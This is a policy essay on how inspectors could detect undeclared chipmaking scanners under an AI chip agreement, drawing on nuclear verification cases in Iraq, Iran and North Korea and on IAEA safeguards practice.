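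The prior probability is the hardest number to choose. The nuclear record gives a rough one for states. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons after promising in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to, which is about 4 per cent of the countries that made the promise. The prior could be much higher for a state that already builds its own scanners, and much lower for any one building in that state.

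### The chance of a miss

The chance of finding a programme grows with each month of searching, just as the chance of a report grows with each foreign seller. If a search has a 5 per cent chance of success each month, it has a 29 per cent chance of failing for 24 months in a row (0.95 to the power of 24), and so a 71 per cent chance of succeeding within two years. The last column of the table assumes that a fifth of programmes leave no sign that the searcher's methods can detect.

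| Length of search | Found, at 5% a month | Found, if a fifth leave no sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 40% | 32% |
| 2 years | 71% | 57% |
| 3 years | 84% | 67% |
| 5 years | 95% | 76% |
| 12 years | Over 99% | 80% |

Searching for longer helps only with programmes that the methods can detect at all. To find the others, the searcher needs a different method.

The AI Futures Project's machine method gives a gap of at least twelve years between the Shenzhen prototype and commercial production. A search with these odds would almost certainly find a typical programme in that time. But if an agreement tolerates few secret chips, the search has to find a machine before it makes its first working chips. The Chinese government wanted working chips three years after the prototype, and insiders expected them after five. If governments need a year to confirm a suspicion and agree on action, a three-year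 gap leaves two years for the search, which gives it a 71 per cent chance of success.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, aims for at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material from declared sites. A search for scanners would need a 9 per cent chance of detection each month to reach 90 per cent in two years.

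For immersion scanners, the first report of production came ten months after the first public report of tests. That is less than the year allowed here for a response, so inspectors would need to find the laboratory before the machine reaches a chip plant.

### Iraq: a method that experts had ruled out

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found a nuclear programme far larger than expected. Davis and Kay, who had both served on the inspection teams, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that it cost $5 billion to $10 billion and involved 27,000 people. The largest part used electromagnetic separation, in which a strong magnet bends the paths of charged uranium atoms so that the lighter ones, which bombs need, land in a separate place.

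Iraq's program had left signs. According to exportcontrols.info, Iraq couldn't make suitable iron for the magnets until June 1990 and ordered large pieces from Europe. Davis and Kay report that it ordered the iron cores in a crude shape that would not arouse suspicion, and finished them at home. A plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, had its own 175-megawatt substation, but during the war analysts had wrongly marked it as a possible centrifuge or missile plant. The IAEA regularly visited Tuwaitha, where Iraq developed the separators, but checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared.

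Experts missed Iraq's programme largely because they thought nobody would use a method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, intelligence agencies also assumed that they would spot such a large and power-hungry project early. Assumptions like these can set the prior so low that strong evidence still leaves the probability small. If an analyst puts the chance at one in ten thousand, evidence that multiplies the odds by 60 raises it to only 0.6 per cent. Searchers could repeat the mistake with scanners by deciding in advance that nobody would build one around a discharge source or an accelerator.

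A defector's account and a set of photographs confirmed Iraq's undeclared enrichment project. The defector, an electrical engineer, fled Iraq in the spring of 1991 and described the project. On 28 June inspectors arrived without notice at a military transport compound at Fallujah. Guards refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove round and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them. Iraq then declared its enrichment programmes, and most of the equipment on the trucks was found to have come from Tarmiya. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) shows the large magnet poles that inspectors later found.

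All earlier visits had come with at least six hours' notice, and all had failed. At another compound, inspectors photographed boxes through the fence on 23 June, but the boxes were gone when Iraq let them in three days later and the compound was empty.

### Natanz: several reports, perhaps one source

In August 2002 an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told the press about a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control researcher, argues in *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) that American intelligence already knew about the site. Analysts had satellite pictures of two enormous holes in the ground, purchase records, and an informant inside the Khan smuggling network. They had given the IAEA the coordinates weeks before the press conference.

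*NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (Lewis, 2007) credits Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security with first publicly identifying Natanz as a centrifuge plant, in December 2002. Lewis believes that someone leaked the American findings to the NCRI, an opposition group, which got the details wrong and described a plant for making nuclear fuel. If so, a searcher who counted the group and the American briefing as two sources would have counted the same evidence twice.

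The public had missed most of the programme's history. Iran eventually told inspectors that it had decided to enrich uranium in 1985, obtained centrifuge drawings around 1987, and worked from 1997 to 2002 at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. By the time anyone publicly named Natanz, Iran was already building the pilot plant and a much larger plant for over 50,000 centrifuges.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2003) shows how slowly Iran responded. The IAEA's director general asked about Natanz in September 2002 and agreed on an October visit, which did not take place until February 2003. Iran declared both plants during that visit. Iran first refused to let inspectors visit the Tehran workshop and take samples, then showed them part of it in March and the rest in May.

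Iran said it had developed its centrifuges without testing them on uranium. According to the IAEA's August 2003 report, samples from the pilot plant contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which didn't fit Iran's declarations. Centrifuge experts judged that Iran could not have developed the machines that far without testing them with uranium gas. Iran then changed its account of when and how the programme began, though it still denied having tested with uranium gas before 2003. Inspectors finally took samples at the workshop in August, and found that Iran had considerably altered the building since March.

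### North Korea: a hall inside a known site

In November 2010 North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a nuclear scientist at Stanford University, into a building at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. He expected to see a few small groups of centrifuges, but *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes a modern hall with about 2,000. He had been inside the same building in February 2008 to check that North Korea had disabled the fuel-rod equipment there.

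Outsiders had plenty of reason to suspect that North Korea was enriching uranium. It had dealt with the Khan network, bought suspicious goods through Chinese companies and told the United Nations in 2009 that its enrichment experiments had succeeded. But outsiders missed the size and location of its enrichment hall. North Korea expelled the foreign inspectors in April 2009, and its officials said construction of the hall began that month. The work took about 19 months. A search with a 5 per cent chance of success each month would have a 62 per cent chance of finding a project that lasted that long.

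North Korea settled the matter itself by showing Hecker's group the hall. But the group couldn't confirm that the machines were running, and their hosts hurried them through and refused to give dimensions. They also couldn't rule out a second hall, which Hecker thought would be hard to detect, since nobody had noticed this one. Similarly, an inspector taken briefly through a chip plant could count the scanners in that room but couldn't tell how well they worked or whether there were others elsewhere.

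### How the IAEA judges a whole state

Before 1991 the IAEA's main agreements with states focused on declared sites. It could request a special inspection elsewhere, but in practice it needed strong evidence of a violation. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led governments to close this gap with a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, which more than half of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states have adopted. In 2003 the IAEA described the protocol as the only way to build high confidence in Iran's programme.

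According to Baker, a state with an Additional Protocol must declare its uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice. At undeclared places, they first wipe surfaces with a cloth to collect particles, and can look further if the samples don't resolve a question. A state may say it can't provide access, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way.

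The IAEA judges a country as a whole using three streams of information, according to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026): what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news, trade data and tips from other governments. Analysts check the three against each other for contradictions about once a year. Software searches open sources twice a day, and an analyst responsible for each country confirms or discards what it finds.

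The IAEA takes a long time to judge whether a country has undeclared nuclear material or activity. For 2021, it had not finished doing so for 60 of the 132 countries with both kinds of agreement. It also depends on intelligence from others. Baker examined four countries where the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it began investigating mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers from the UN Security Council.

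Baker knows of no state that has built a secret nuclear fuel plant while under an Additional Protocol. But few may have tried, so the Protocol's ability to detect one is nearly untested. The IAEA discovered undeclared activities in Iran during the years when the Protocol applied there.

### What carries over to scanners

Baker applies these methods to AI chips and specifically considers undeclared chipmaking machines. If the machine might be in a declared plant, inspectors could search the rooms, compare the building with its plans, check the plant's purchases and watch what enters and leaves. If the whole plant might be secret, governments would rely on satellites, suppliers' sales records and inspections of suspect places. All of these methods have nuclear precedents. Baker concludes that checking AI chips could become about as hard as problems that nuclear inspectors have managed, but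 only after substantial preparation.

The comparison with uranium enrichment does not hold for physical traces. Enrichment leaves particles with an unusual mix of isotopes, which can survive cleaning and let inspectors tell what happened in a room years earlier. A scanner leaves no such distinctive trace, because the tin from an EUV source is also found in solder, and any chip plant or university laboratory uses resist. Once the scanner has been removed, inspectors can examine only the room and the paperwork.

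Even after a scanner is removed, the room can provide evidence, because a separate concrete block in the floor, hydrogen pipes, an oversized power supply and a crane would together be hard to explain in an empty warehouse. EUV machines are too big and heavy to move quickly. Iraq cleared a compound of boxed equipment in three days, so a day's notice is probably short enough for an EUV scanner, but three days might not be. The notice should be shorter if inspectors are looking for one immersion scanner among many in a working plant, because the plant could mix up records or take parts out much faster than it could remove the machine.

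Great powers have also accepted less than the Additional Protocol requires. Under the treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles, each side inspected only sites the other had declared, and used satellites and spies to look for secret ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds both the United States and China, lets a member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

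### From a suspicion to a report

An inspector who suspects an undeclared scanner should copy supplier records and order satellite images of the site before asking the state to explain, because the builder could change the records or the site. A written answer is useful even if it is false, because inspectors can check it. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought barite, a heavy mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. The shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the delivery after Israel bombed a building that inspectors later concluded was very likely a reactor.

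An inspector who suspects an undeclared scanner could ask specific questions about the state's explanation. If the state says the glass is for a telescope, the inspector can ask for the telescope's design and the weight of each mirror, then compare them with what the supplier shipped. If the state says a new hall is for satellite cameras, the inspector can ask why the hall needs hydrogen.

If the answers don't settle the matter, the next step is to request a visit. The agreement should set deadlines, for example two weeks for a written answer and 24 hours for access. It took five months to arrange the visit to Natanz. A country is more likely to refuse a visit if the site contains a scanner, so a refusal raises the probability that there is one, but it isn't proof, since the site could contain another military secret.

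The last step is a report. The IAEA can report that it can't verify that a state is keeping its promises, without having to prove that the state is building a bomb. Governments then decide what to do. A scanner agreement needs the same rule, because otherwise a state could avoid any finding by refusing to let inspectors in. The report should separate what inspectors saw from what they infer, and list the questions the state didn't answer.

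### Inside a lithography hall

Inspectors could settle the most important points with simple methods. They could count the machines, compare serial numbers with the declared list, and measure the rooms against floor plans to expose a hidden bay. They could tell an EUV scanner from an immersion scanner by its vacuum chamber and its source, without looking inside the optics. Each machine's counter would show how many wafers it had exposed, though inspectors would need a way to check that nobody had reset it.

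Inspectors couldn't measure overlay or yield by walking through the hall. They would need test wafers, which the host would be much less willing to provide than to allow a visit. These measurements are necessary if an agreement counts only scanners above some level of performance, but not if it limits the number of scanners regardless of performance.

Plant owners would worry most about their process recipes, mask patterns and customers' designs. Operators could cover screens, masks and wafer carriers while leaving the machines' outlines and number plates visible. In American and Russian missile inspections, the host similarly put soft covers over the warheads so that visitors could count them without seeing their shape. Host escorts could take the photographs, and each side could check the other's instruments. According to an IAEA report that Baker quotes, there has been no substantiated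 case of the agency leaking a state's confidential safeguards information.

Permanent monitors at the gates would see even less. At a few missile factories, up to 30 foreign monitors watched the exits and checked only objects large enough to hold a banned missile, without entering the plant. Monitors at a chip plant could ignore boxes of wafers and open only crates that could hold a scanner's lens, stages or source. They would catch a delivery but not a machine already inside, so inspectors would have to count the scanners once at the start.

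### False accusations and missed machines

Acting on a suspicion makes sense when the expected cost of doing nothing exceeds the expected cost of being wrong. If a missed scanner costs M and a mistaken response costs F, the response is worth it when the probability of a scanner is above

F ÷ (F + M)

The table sets the cost of a missed scanner at 100. The other costs are invented too.

| Response | Cost if there is no scanner | Worth doing above |
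|---|---|---|
| Quiet check with suppliers | 1 | 1% |
| Written question to the state | 5 | 5% |
| Inspection at short notice | 25 | 20% |
| Public accusation and sanctions | 900 | 90% |

On these figures, the optics institute with three independent signs (55 per cent) deserves an inspection but not an accusation. If the signs came from one informant (7.5 per cent), a supplier check and a written question would be enough. A false accusation is weighted so heavily in the table because it could break up the agreement, and then nobody would be looking for scanners. A missed scanner does more harm when the agreement tolerates only a few thousand secret chips, because one crude machine could make that many.

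Governments have made serious mistakes of this kind. In 2002 the CIA judged that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges, and the claim became part of the case for war. Investigators later concluded that the tubes were for rockets. In a 2025 episode of FDD's *The Iran Breakdown*, a guest says that the centrifuge pioneer Gernot Zippe had called the CIA's reading "ridiculous", and that the experts who knew better were suppressed. The likelihood ratio of an unusual order depends on who else might want the goods, and the people best able to judge that are often engineers outside the intelligence service.

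Misreading a programme can also end talks that might have settled the matter. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* argues that the American envoy Steve Witkoff mischaracterised Iran's nuclear programme, and that this probably contributed to President Trump's belief, before the United States attacked, that the talks were failing.

### Who should judge

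A single state can act fastest and often has the best intelligence, but other states will suspect its motives, especially if it shows no evidence, as with the American claim in 2026 about an ASML scanner in China.

No single government holds all the supplier records for scanner parts, but a coalition of the countries that make the parts could combine theirs. The coalition's findings would be better informed than one state's, but hardly more convincing to China, because China would see the members as competitors and their companies would profit from any sanctions on Chinese toolmakers.

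An international body has the best chance of being believed by everyone. It would still need tips from governments, but it would have to check them itself before relying on them, since a finding that only repeated one government's claim would be no more credible than the claim itself. It could protect a source by asking its own questions about a site without revealing why it chose that site.

The body also needs to be able to start an inspection without the suspect's consent. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would begin with an Executive Council of only the United States and China, so if inspections required a council vote, either country could block one on its own territory. The treaty also supports each country's independent efforts to check on the other, which would help if the council deadlocked.

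The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which isn't in force, would require 30 of 51 council members to approve an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. The Convention's rule would suit scanners much better, because a suspected country and a few allies couldn't block an inspection. Governments would still decide on sanctions, but they would be debating a list of machines counted by neutral inspectors.
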